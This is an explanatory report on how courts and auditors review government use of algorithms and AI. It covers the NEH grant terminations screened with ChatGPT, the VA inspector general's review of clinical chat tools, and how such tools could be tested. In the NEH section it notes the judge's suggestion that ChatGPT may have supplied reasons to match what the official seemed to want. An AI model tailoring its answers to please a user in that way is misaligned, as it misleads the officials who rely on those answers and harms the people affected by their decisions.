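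Judges accept imperfect models if the agency explains its assumptions reasonably, but only within limits. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of a generic air-pollution model that didn't fit the known behaviour of the chemical in question. But that challenger was an industry association that could point to the chemistry, while Walter has only his own file. When judges do look at the substance of a decision, Caputo writes, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than correct. An agency can therefore win in court with a sensible-sounding explanation and no test results.

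The second doctrine comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency's lawyers could not defend Walter's refusal by arguing that he had also missed a deadline. They also could not rely on reasons a chatbot wrote after an officer had refused a claim, because the reasons must be the ones that led to the decision. But a person who wins under *Chenery* may get only a new decision. The Court sent that case back to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reached the same result for better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

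Both doctrines depend on the administrative record. The agency compiles it, and courts presume it is complete unless the challenger gives good reason to doubt it. In Walter's case, the record should include the input data, the score, the model version, the pension letter and any test results officials considered. A validation study that the agency runs after he sues normally comes too late to help the agency. For the same reason, Walter may struggle to use an inspector general's report published a year after the refusal.

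The Constitution separately requires due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court held that the government could stop a person's disability benefits without first holding a hearing, because the person could get one afterwards. The Court weighed three things: the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

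The heating agency's tests would help a court with this balance. A household without heat in January has a strong interest in the payment, and the model's flags are wrong 88% of the time. Suppose the extra safeguard is for an officer to spend 45 minutes checking each flag before holding the payment. Checking 400 flags a month would take 300 hours and cost $12,000 at $40 an hour. If the allowance is $300, stopping the 48 improper claims would save $14,400. The agency could pay for the checks out of the savings and spare 352 households a wrongful hold.

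Without those tests, assessing the second factor is mostly guesswork. Due process also protects only people who have a legal claim to the benefit. Someone already receiving a benefit that a statute guarantees has such a claim. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a first-time applicant does, although several appeals courts have held that one does.

### Four rulings on formulas and scores

*K.W. v. Armstrong* is unusual because the judge ruled on whether the formula worked. Idaho used one to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When some of the budgets fell, the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret, and its notices didn't explain the cuts. The lawsuit revealed that, when building the formula, the state had found so many errors and gaps in its historical data that it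 threw out most of the records. In March 2016 the federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of due process. He also found the appeals process inadequate, partly because people didn't know what they had to prove to get a bigger budget.

Houston's school district rated teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results, and it could use low scores as a reason to end a contract. SAS kept its code secret, the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, and the district did not check them. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find a mistake in their scores. He rejected their claim that the scores were too irrational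 to use at all, because the law sets a low standard for whether a policy is rational. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The judge accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but said the remedy in such a case is to overturn the policy of using secret scores for high-stakes decisions.

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) was decided on how the state had adopted its software. Nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours, and many people lost hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order blocking the change because the state's public notice had not made clear that the algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. The court did not have to decide whether anyone's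 hours were correct. On this reasoning, the state could have lawfully adopted the same algorithm by describing it properly and taking comments.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool's owner kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without it. The court required future reports to carry warnings, including that the method was secret, that the scores described groups and not individuals, and that some studies had raised questions about how the tool treated minority offenders. It also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison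 someone or for how long.

The weak point in *Loomis* is the court's reliance on the sentencing judge's own account of what influenced the sentence. A judge may sincerely believe that a "high risk" label made no difference and be mistaken, and the Wisconsin court had no override rates or comparison cases to test this. A warning also helps only if judges know how to use it.

### Humanities grants screened with ChatGPT

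In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. The reasons for many of the terminations came from ChatGPT. McMahon (2026) ruled for the grant holders on May 7 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which covers nearly everything a reviewer would want to reconstruct.

Staff at the endowment had already rated existing grants for any connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the administration opposed. Two men from the cost-cutting team DOGE, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. For grants that the staff had rated "not applicable", Fox pasted the short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT. He asked whether it related "at all to DEI" and requested an answer of under 120 characters beginning with "Yes" or "No". He didn't define DEI and didn't know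 how ChatGPT applied the term. The answer was "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and for a project to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts.

Neither man read the grant applications. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's answer. 1,057 grants were labelled as DEI and ended on that basis alone.

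The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did disagree. He did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT, but he emailed Fox that grants with no DEI component should continue, adding that it was "your decision". The two men rejected his recommendation. Fox sent the termination letters from an account outside the agency, and DOGE staff had typed McDonald's signature on them. Fox reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 letters to organisations went out in one night. An auditor who checked only that each letter carried the right official's name would have passed all of them.

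One version of the letter told grant holders that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and materially failed to comply with their terms. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, which did not explain how anyone had chosen which grants to end. In December 2025 the judge ruled that this record was not enough for the review that *State Farm* requires, and ordered the government to complete it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The new evidence also changed the result. In July 2025, before the grant holders had obtained it, the judge had thought them unlikely to prove that DOGE lacked authority to end the grants. After seeing the emails and sworn testimony, she found that DOGE did lack that authority.

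The judge held the terminations unlawful on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government ended grants because it disliked the views it associated with them, which the First Amendment forbids.
- **Equal protection.** The terminations violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment.
- **Authority.** Congress gave power over the grants to the endowment's chairperson, advised by a council, and gave DOGE none.

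She permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations and ordered it to rescind the letters. The injunction does not require immediate payment of grant money, and the endowment may still act on individual grants for lawful reasons. The judge did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Supreme Court orders in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and ruling on the claims would have given the grant holders no further relief.

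The government argued that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. The judge answered that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that officials had written the question and adopted the answers. Other courts may well follow this reasoning, although a district court's ruling doesn't bind them. Agencies that buy a model and blame the vendor should expect the same answer.

The case is weaker authority on AI itself. The judge did not hold that using ChatGPT to review grants is arbitrary, and she said it did not matter whether the DEI labels were accurate. The free-speech problem would have been the same if interns had written the explanations. Based on the poor quality of the answers, she suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to match what Fox seemed to want, but nobody had tested this by asking the question in different ways.

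Another federal judge, Sara Ellis, criticised the use of ChatGPT in passing in a November 2025 opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. Body-camera video showed an agent giving ChatGPT a short description and some images and asking it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the reports' credibility and might explain why they didn't match the video. An appeals court soon suspended the accompanying order because it was too broad, not because of the remark about ChatGPT. The video shows reviewers that a written account can also be a tool's output.

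### Whether existing law is enough

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law can accommodate machine learning if agencies use it responsibly. They note that officials have always relied on instruments and statistics. In their view, an agency that uses an algorithm has not given away its power, because people still have to choose what the algorithm should optimise. Courts weigh the risk of error in due process cases, and Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm's errors are easier to measure than a person's. They also think that an agency can give adequate reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose and data and showing that it works, without tracing how it combined every variable.

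Congress gives agencies broad powers because they are supposed to have expertise and to use judgement in cases that a statute can't foresee. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argue that an agency gives up the qualities that justified its powers when it hands a decision to software that its own staff can't explain. They want agencies to keep using automation, but to choose tools that add to their expertise.

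Much of the disagreement is about what agencies will do in practice. Coglianese and Lehr describe an agency that validates its model and can defend the result. Houston's school district had not checked its scores, and Idaho's formula proved flawed when examined closely. These cases show that the safeguards Coglianese and Lehr rely on can be missing for years before a judge notices. They don't show how common such failures are, because they came to court only after something had gone wrong.

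Calo and Citron's argument still has force when a model works well. If the heating model's flags were right 95% of the time and Walter were in the other 5%, an official would still need to understand his case well enough to correct it. But human officials also make mistakes they can't explain, and a court that insisted on human judgement could leave more people wrongly refused. According to Caputo, outsiders need to understand both the reasons for a decision and who was responsible for it. The humanities grant letters concealed the reasons and carried the wrong person's name. Caputo's remedy, that courts defer to agencies that audit their tools properly, would help more with concealed reasons than with unclear responsibility.

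### A proposed evidence rule for machine output

The federal courts' rule-making committees have proposed a rule on machine-generated evidence, Federal Rule of Evidence 707. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to meet the standard for experts by showing that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were reliably applied. The outputs of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

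The committees published the proposal in August 2025, over the Justice Department's opposition, and took comments until February 16, 2026. An evidence rule also needs approval from the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body, and the Supreme Court, and then Congress has time to block it, so Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2027. The committees may have revised or dropped it since the comments closed, so it's worth checking its status before citing it.

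The rule would not help Walter much. Agency hearings mostly don't follow the federal rules of evidence, and a court reviewing his refusal will normally look at the agency's record without holding a trial. The rule would matter more when the government sues someone. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties, so those cases now belong in federal court. If an agency offered a model's fraud score as evidence in such a case, it would have to show that the score was reliable, and an unexplained figure like the heating vendor's 95% would probably not be enough.

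## Assessing chat tools whose answers vary

A reviewer who has the right version of the heating model can run it twice on Walter's data and expect the same score. A chat tool may not give the same answer twice, because it usually picks each piece of text partly at random. This is a problem for a reviewer when officials copy the answers into records that other people rely on.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national health system for veterans. It allows staff to use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which it created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians use them.

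### Open-ended uses and changing answers

A tool that does one job can have one accuracy figure. VA reports 98.12% accuracy for software that pre-fills a memo about toxic exposure from a veteran's records, according to Military Times' *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (2026). No single figure could describe VA GPT's accuracy, because one employee uses it to shorten an email and another to summarise ten years of treatment. Each new prompt (the instruction typed into the tool) creates a new use, so an annual inventory can't list them all.

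The wording of the prompt also affects the answer. Suppose a doctor gives a chat tool the transcript of a visit in which nobody mentioned allergies, and asks for a complete clinic note. The tool might add "no known allergies" because clinic notes usually contain that line. It would be less likely to do so if the doctor told it to use only the transcript and to write "not discussed" for anything missing. An auditor who tested only the second prompt wouldn't learn much about how the tool responds to the first.

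Vendors also change their products. Neither tool could search the web during the inspectors' review, but VA's health arm, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), later reported that Copilot Chat could. A test from January might not describe the product clinicians were using under the same name by June. VA may also replace its tools. It plans to buy a department-wide AI product and wants a contractor that could later move users to a different one, according to ExecutiveGov's *VA Seeks Input on Enterprise AI Support Services* (2026).

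Finally, a doctor can paste the answer into a patient's health record, and VA has no way to identify the text afterwards. A reviewer wouldn't know which notes to look at, and couldn't tell from a note whether the doctor wrote it, checked it or pasted it unread. With Walter's claim, a reviewer could at least look up the model's score and the officer's 90 seconds.

### What the VA inspectors found

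The inspectors began on October 14, 2025, and lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown. In January they warned in a memorandum, VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of these tools. The memorandum made no recommendations, and the inspectors stated that they had followed the Blue Book except for its reporting standard. The full report, published on June 11, lists no such exception.

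The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders. They found no way to measure how many clinicians used the tools for patient care, so they looked at an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of the 135 prompts in it, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarising and 6 for other purposes.

The 79 prompts are good evidence that staff were preparing to use the tools for clinical work. They don't show that 59% of all use is clinical, because the collection contains only what people chose to share. A shared prompt doesn't prove that its output reached a patient's record. Even without an estimate of clinical use, the inspectors could show that VA should have expected it. VA hosted the app on its own site, and its AI teams gave presentations on AI in health care and shared instructions for writing clinical documents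 with VA GPT.

VA classified Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note, as high-impact. That made it subject to OMB's requirements for testing, an impact assessment and monitoring. VA classified neither chat tool as high-impact, although a doctor who gives VA GPT a transcript and a suitable prompt gets much the same kind of document.

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the tools were like search engines, and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors rightly called the analogy flawed, because a search engine finds links while a chat tool writes new text. A doctor who uses a search engine still has to write the note, but a chat tool can draft it. Copilot Chat can now search the web, but it still writes new text.

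OMB's rules classify uses, not products, so they don't require an impact assessment for every email written with a chat tool. VA could list "drafting clinical notes with a chat tool" as a high-impact use and fairly treat most other chat as harmless. Its inventory also had a category for uses that it had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that VA put nothing in that category, so outsiders have no explanation there for the chat tools.

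### No mention of AI in the safety reports

VHA staff report medical errors and near misses through the Joint Patient Safety Reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

An AI error could appear in that search only if somebody noticed the mistake, knew that a chat tool had written the passage, and typed that into a form that had no category for AI errors. A nurse who finds the wrong dose in an unlabelled note would probably report a medication error. The AI lead at VHA's National Center for Patient Safety told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an incident by what happened to the patient and never identify the tool's part in it. In WMAR-2 News' *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* (2026), Inspector General Cheryl Mason described each medical professional as "kind of on their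 own" about how and where to report.

A search of incident reports for mentions of AI would often find nothing even if the tools had caused many incidents. Suppose AI-drafted notes contributed to 500 reported incidents in a year, and each report had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning AI. The search would then have about a 61% chance of finding nothing. A result of zero therefore doesn't show whether AI caused harm, but it does support the inspectors' narrower conclusion that VA couldn't readily detect patterns of AI-related errors.

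An auditor could learn more by starting with known errors. If 30 clinicians each described a serious mistake they had caught in a chat tool's draft, the auditor could look for those 30 near misses in the reporting system. Finding only two would suggest that the system misses most such errors.

In 2025 the patient safety center asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the agencies reached no formal decision. After the January memorandum, the center planned to add an AI category in a coming update and to teach staff to recognise AI-related errors. Reports that mention AI will probably increase after that, but much of the increase will come from better reporting and won't necessarily mean the tools have become more dangerous.

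### VA's defence and its response

FEDagent's *VA Watchdog Flags Patient Safety Risks from AI Use* (2026) quotes the response of VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, to the January memorandum. He said that "VA clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that the appropriate staff always make the decisions about care. His argument has some merit, because a doctor who was in the room is much better placed to spot an invented symptom than a benefits officer is to spot a wrong flag.

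But the next doctor to read the note wasn't in the room, and even the doctor who was may struggle to remember the twentieth patient of the day. According to MeriTalk's *VA AI Chief*, clinicians also review and approve the notes from VA's AI scribes before they enter the record. The same argument would suggest that these scribes aren't high-impact, but VA classifies Ambient AI Scribe as high-impact.

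VA's AI leaders also had instructions from an OMB memo to remove needless bureaucracy. One told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Quick access may have real benefits. In a VA survey, VA GPT users reported saving an average of two to three hours a week, according to MeriTalk's *VA Reports 367 AI Use Cases in 2025 as Deployments Expand*. But the OMB memo also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

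The inspectors recommended that VHA define which clinical uses it permits, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and add AI risks to its patient safety programmes. VHA agreed to the first recommendation in principle and to the other two in full. Its plan usefully goes beyond the recommendations by including performance assessments before deployment as well as continuing monitoring. VHA also promised penalties for inappropriate use and "transparency mechanisms", which could include labels on AI-drafted text. It aims to do all of this by April 2027 but did not commit to restricting clinical use in the meantime. In July 2026 the VA OIG website still listed all three recommendations as open.

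### An error rate from another study

The inspectors did not report testing either tool. As an indication of how often such tools make errors, they cited a 2025 study by Elham Asgari and colleagues, *A Framework to Assess Clinical Safety and Hallucination Rates of LLMs for Medical Text Summarisation*. They said it found a hallucination rate of 1.5% when AI wrote clinical documents. (A hallucination is false or invented information presented as fact.) The researchers rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The tool also left out 3.5% of the sentences that contained relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were major.

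The inspectors reported omissions as a percentage of sentences but didn't say what the 1.5% hallucination rate is a percentage of. If 1.5% of notes contain a hallucination, about 1 note in 150 contains a major one. If 1.5% of sentences do, and the errors are spread at random, about 26% of 20-sentence notes contain a hallucination and about 12% contain a major one.

The rate may not apply to VA's tools in any case, because results in this field vary widely. Published hallucination rates for AI summaries of medical text run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The inspectors' figure is at the bottom of that range. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four models hallucinated at rates of 23% to 25% when summarising reports on the removal of blood clots. At least two of them were small open models,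 and the products VA uses may well do better. But VA hasn't published a hallucination rate for them, and its clinicians write their own prompts.

The study supports the inspectors' argument that these errors happen, can be serious and depend partly on the prompt. That is a good reason for VA to test its tools. VA can't use the study to work out how many of its own patients' notes contain an error.

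### What a test would need

Researchers have already tested AI scribes in ways that an auditor could adapt. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* describes visits that researchers staged at VHA's simulation center in February 2025, with actors as patients. Sixteen specialists took part, and some visits included a translator, a family member or a noisy interruption. Two AI scribes recorded every visit at the same time, so differences between their notes couldn't come from differences between patients.

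A second VHA-led study compared AI scribes with clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) identifies Ashok Reddy as the study's lead author. Eleven AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from each of five recorded visits, and six raters scored each note without knowing who or what had written it, NEJM Clinician reported. The clinicians' notes scored higher on all five visits, but the difference was not statistically significant on two of them, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*. The gap was widest for a visit with background noise, where clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and AI scribes scored 20.3, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

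Five visits is a small sample, and an average over 11 products doesn't describe any one of them. A chat tool that works from typed text also doesn't have to cope with audio noise. The scribes' results may not carry over to VA GPT, but the same method can be used to assess it.

A smaller comparison had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and clinicians' notes 34.6, over 18 pairs. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5), though with so few pairs the accuracy difference could be due to chance. A high total score can still hide errors that could hurt patients, so testers should count serious errors separately.

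For VA's chat tools, a test might look like this:

| Part of the test | What the testers do | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Choose a few clinical prompts that staff really use and keep the exact wording | Nobody knows which instructions the result applies to |
| Fixed cases | Use 200 recorded or staged visits, including difficult ones | A change in the error rate may only mean that the patients were different |
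| Repeated runs | Produce five notes for each visit, each in a new conversation | Testers mistake one lucky answer for the tool's usual behaviour |
| Blind scoring | Mix in notes by clinicians; scorers check each note against the recording and count inventions and omissions, using a definition of "major" set in advance | Scorers are harder or easier on notes they know came from AI |
| Log | Save the date, product, version if the vendor discloses it, settings such as web search, and the full prompt, input and output | Nobody can tell whether a later change came from an update |

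Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 notes (2%) contain a major error. If all 20 come from four visits, with all five runs wrong for each, something about those visits makes the tool fail. Perhaps the patients took two drugs with similar names, and a better prompt might help. If the errors come from 20 different visits, with one bad run in five, they look more like chance, and comparing two drafts for the same visit would expose many of them. Testers who ran each visit once would expect about four errors in either case, so they couldn't tell the two apart.

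A test that finds no errors also needs careful reporting. Suppose testers check 300 independent outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, they would still get this result about 5% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). They can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the error rate after such a test is 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. A hospital network that uses the tool to draft 10,000 notes a week could still have errors in up to about 100 of them.

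The outputs also have to be independent. If the testers ran ten visits 30 times each, they would have 300 outputs but only ten patients. In the worst case, where the tool always handles a given visit the same way, those 300 outputs would be no more informative than ten. The true share of visits the tool gets wrong could then be as high as 26%.

At 15 minutes a note, with one scorer per note, testing a single prompt on 200 visits would take 250 hours of scoring. VA could hardly do that for all 79 shared clinical prompts, let alone for every prompt its clinicians write. It could approve a short list of tested prompts for clinical notes and tell staff to use those. The inspectors similarly suggested that an organised approach to refining and testing prompts could improve the output. After each update, testers could rerun a smaller set of the same visits and do the full test again only if the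 results changed.

Even a good test of drafts doesn't show what ends up in patients' records, because clinicians correct some of the mistakes. To measure that, VA would have to label AI-drafted notes and save each draft with the signed version. If 2% of drafts contained a major error and clinicians corrected three-quarters of those, 0.5% of the signed notes would still have one. The labels would also let VA find every affected patient if it later found a fault.

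VA has less time for this than its April 2027 target suggests, because its use of AI for notes is growing. MeriTalk reported that more than 12,000 providers now use AI note-taking technology. *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots* (Robles, 2026) reports that VA wants to expand it through a department-wide contract.

### Inspectors who use the same tool

The VA inspectors disclosed that they had themselves used Copilot Chat while preparing the June report, to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated. They then checked that the output was faithful to the source material, edited the report and took full responsibility for it. The report cites only original sources. The practice has continued, judging by *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile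 healthcare facility audits* (Graham, September 2026).

VA OIG employees must fill in a questionnaire before starting any new AI use, and a subcommittee reviews proposals and can withdraw its approval, according to the office's *Compliance Plan for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) describes how the office also uses AI to transcribe and summarise recorded interviews. The office has declared no high-impact uses of its own.

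The inspectors wrote that their use of AI is not high-impact because AI is never the principal basis for their decisions. VA makes a similar argument about its clinicians. The inspectors' case is stronger because they described a set of evaluated prompts and a check against the sources, and because a bad interview summary won't lead to a patient getting the wrong medicine. But they published no error rate for their prompts, so outsiders have to trust that the checking works.

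The ordinary rules on evidence also apply when inspectors use AI. A finding about what an official said in an interview should rest on the recording, because a chat tool's summary is not evidence of what was said. Inspectors also have to document their evidence and analysis, so it makes sense to keep the prompt, the output and the date with the working papers. Another inspector might get a different summary from the same prompt, but could still check the finding against the recording.

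Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose a tool summarises 40 interviews and leaves out the one official who contradicted the rest. Checking each statement in the summary against the transcripts won't reveal the gap. An inspector has to start from the transcripts and look for what the summary left out. The inspectors' description of their check doesn't make clear whether they did this. A team could read a random sample of transcripts in full and list the important points before looking at the summary. An inspector should read the full transcript of any interview that could overturn a finding.

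## Joining the legal and technical findings and getting faults corrected

Lawyers and testers usually review a system at different times and from different documents. Even if both do their work properly, the agency can end up using a model in a way that neither has approved.

Suppose counsel at the heating agency cleared the model when its flags only set the reading order, and nobody told them when officers began holding payments. The data team then measures the model's precision at 12% without asking what officers do with the flags. Nobody has lied, but counsel doesn't know the precision either, and the data team doesn't know that the legal approval covered only setting the reading order.

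### One description, and what reopens it

The agency could prevent this by having counsel, the programme manager and the data team all sign a short description of how the system is used. The description should also list the changes that would require new legal and technical reviews.

| Entry | What the heating agency writes | What reopens both reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Flags set the order in which officers read claims | Anyone uses a flag to hold, reduce or refuse a payment |
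| Version | 2.1, with a cutoff of 0.8 | On 1,000 stored claims, a new version or cutoff changes the number of flags by more than a quarter |
| Data | Tax, pension and address records | The agency adds or replaces a source |
| Reasons | Officers write their own, from the file | Letters start to use text that the software supplies |
| Error tolerance | At least 6% of flagged claims are improper, twice the rate of random picks | Two monthly samples in a row fall below 6% |

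The instruction to hold payments would have reopened review under the first row, even if the model hadn't changed. It might not have met Caputo's trigger for new public process, which starts from an update to the model. Caputo would ask whether the update changes outcomes, the factors behind them, the treatment of particular groups or the system's basic design. After a material update, the agency would revise its documents, announce the change and explain the expected effect.

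The table uses two features that Caputo suggests, a threshold that the agency sets in advance and a constant set of test cases to run before and after retraining. The last row covers changes that nobody at the agency makes, such as a factory closure that brings in thousands of unfamiliar but honest claims.

### Reasons, averages and a tolerable error rate

Courts ask whether an agency gave a person a sound reason, while testers report how often a model is right across thousands of people. A judge can't tell from "12% precision" whether the agency was right to refuse Walter. Testers can help by grouping their results by the reason the agency gave.

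Suppose 250 of the 400 flagged claimants got a letter saying their income was over the limit, and 10 of their claims were improper (4%). The other 150 got a letter saying that two claims had come from their address, and 38 of their claims were improper (25%). Counsel could then advise the agency to stop sending the income letters until somebody has checked the data feed that produced the error in Walter's file.

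No general rule of federal administrative law says what error rate is too high, so the agency has to set its own limit. It can start by working out what its current practice implies. Suppose that stopping an improper claim saves $300 and that a wrongful hold does a household harm worth *h* dollars. Holding flagged payments does more good than harm only if precision is above *h* ÷ (*h* + 300).

If the agency values the harm at $100, the break-even precision is 25%. At $300 it is 50%, so the agency's goal that half of held payments should prove improper implies that a wrongful hold is as bad as a lost payment. At a precision of 12%, the holds are worthwhile only if *h* is below about $41. An official who approves them is accepting that about three more weeks without heating money does a family less than about $41 of harm. The calculation is crude because it leaves out staff time and any fraud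 that the holds deter, but it gives a senior official a definite choice to sign or refuse to sign.

Counsel then has to determine whether the statute allows the tradeoff. If it requires payment within 14 days of a complete application, a 31-day hold on a proper claim is unlawful however precise the model is. If it allows a reasonable time for checking, counsel can cite that provision alongside the chosen figure. Caputo proposes that agencies explain in the administrative record how they chose which error rates to tolerate, so that officials can't present a political choice as a technical one.

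### Privileged advice and vendors' secrets

Legal advice is privileged, and a vendor may treat its test results as a trade secret, so the legal and technical reviewers may each lack documents that the other has. The agency can keep the signed description separate from counsel's analysis so that testers and outside auditors can read the facts counsel relied on without seeing the advice.

Agencies can best deal with vendors' secrets when they write the contract. Once a case is in court, Caputo suggests a protective order, under which the vendor shows its material to the judge and the challengers' experts, who may not publish it. This protects the vendor's business, but other people the model scored will learn little unless the judge's ruling describes the fault. Caputo also argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate shouldn't make decisions that affect people's rights.

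### Caputo's case for deferring to audits

Caputo wants to change administrative law so that agencies have a reason to join the two kinds of review. The Model and System Dossier would describe whether a person checks every output, only some or none, and whether any reviewers use their discretion in practice. It would also include error rates for different groups, the results of attempts to make the system fail, the level of drift that triggers a review, and an explanation of anything the vendor refuses to disclose. An agency would write more for a tool that recommends denying disability benefits than for one that sorts mail.

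OMB's memo already asks for some of this, but it gives the public no rights. Because the Dossier would be part of the administrative record, people challenging a decision could argue in court that the agency's testing or monitoring was inadequate.

In return, an agency that kept a proper Dossier, tested and monitored its system, and had an independent body verify the work would get a presumption that the technical side of its decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the agency's tests missed, but a general complaint that software can't be trusted would fail.

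Caputo argues that courts should defer to audits because a judge can't easily say whether an air-pollution model uses the right parameters, but can say whether the agency validated the model and kept checking it. Deferring to audits would favor an agency that measured something over one that gave the most persuasive account of its software.

Caputo proposes three kinds of auditor. Units inside each agency would check its own systems, though Caputo accepts that they may share the blind spots of the teams they review. GAO and inspectors general would check from outside, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, could help decide what a Dossier should contain. A central office, possibly in OMB, would concentrate on the systems that affect people most, much as an OMB office now reviews major regulations.

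### Can auditors verify what courts cannot?

Auditors have advantages over judges. They can demand an agency's records without a lawsuit, draw a random sample of decisions and have investigators recheck them without seeing the model's output. A judge normally sees one person's file and whatever evidence the parties submit.

However, auditors have often not used these advantages when reviewing government AI. TIGTA's review of the IRS selection models and the VA inspectors' review of chat tools relied mainly on interviews and documents, and the Netherlands Court of Audit mostly checks controls. A court that deferred to such audits would often be relying on evidence that the documentation was in order, rather than on tests of the system.

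Judges have also found faults that no auditor had reported. Idaho's care-budget formula failed in court after a lawsuit revealed problems with its data, and the humanities grant holders obtained documents showing that ChatGPT had been used. Someone who has lost money has a stronger reason to keep investigating than an auditor with many other assignments. A presumption in the agency's favour would make such cases harder to win, because Walter would need an expert to find the specific flaw. Caputo replies that the Dossier would give challengers evidence they now lack, but this would help Walter much only if the Dossier was candid.

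A mandatory audit can also measure the wrong thing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit every year for employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The auditor compares how often the tool favours people of different sexes and races. The law sets no result that counts as failing. It also doesn't require the auditor to test whether the tool picks good employees, so an employer could publish excellent audit results for software that chose candidates at random.

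Audits also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They are writing about the companies that build the most advanced AI, whose products change much faster than a typical fraud model, but those products include hospital chat tools. They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

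Brundage and colleagues also grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception. They think the top two levels aren't feasible yet. If government audits carried a similar grade, a judge could see whether the auditor had recalculated a figure or copied it from the agency.

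Caputo also addresses the objection that the Dossier is just more paperwork for agencies that already have too much. Caputo replies that one audit can support thousands of decisions, so oversight should cost less per decision as systems grow, but says the proposal fails if audit costs rise in step with the complexity of the models. Whether the cost per decision falls probably depends on the type of system. One blind test of the heating model covers every claim it scores until something changes, but a test of a chat tool covers one prompt, and VA staff had shared 79 clinical prompts.

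Caputo hopes that AI systems will eventually check other AI systems' decisions far more cheaply. That could work well for spotting inconsistent decisions. It wouldn't have helped Walter, because a second model would have used the same file, which listed an income of $2,900.

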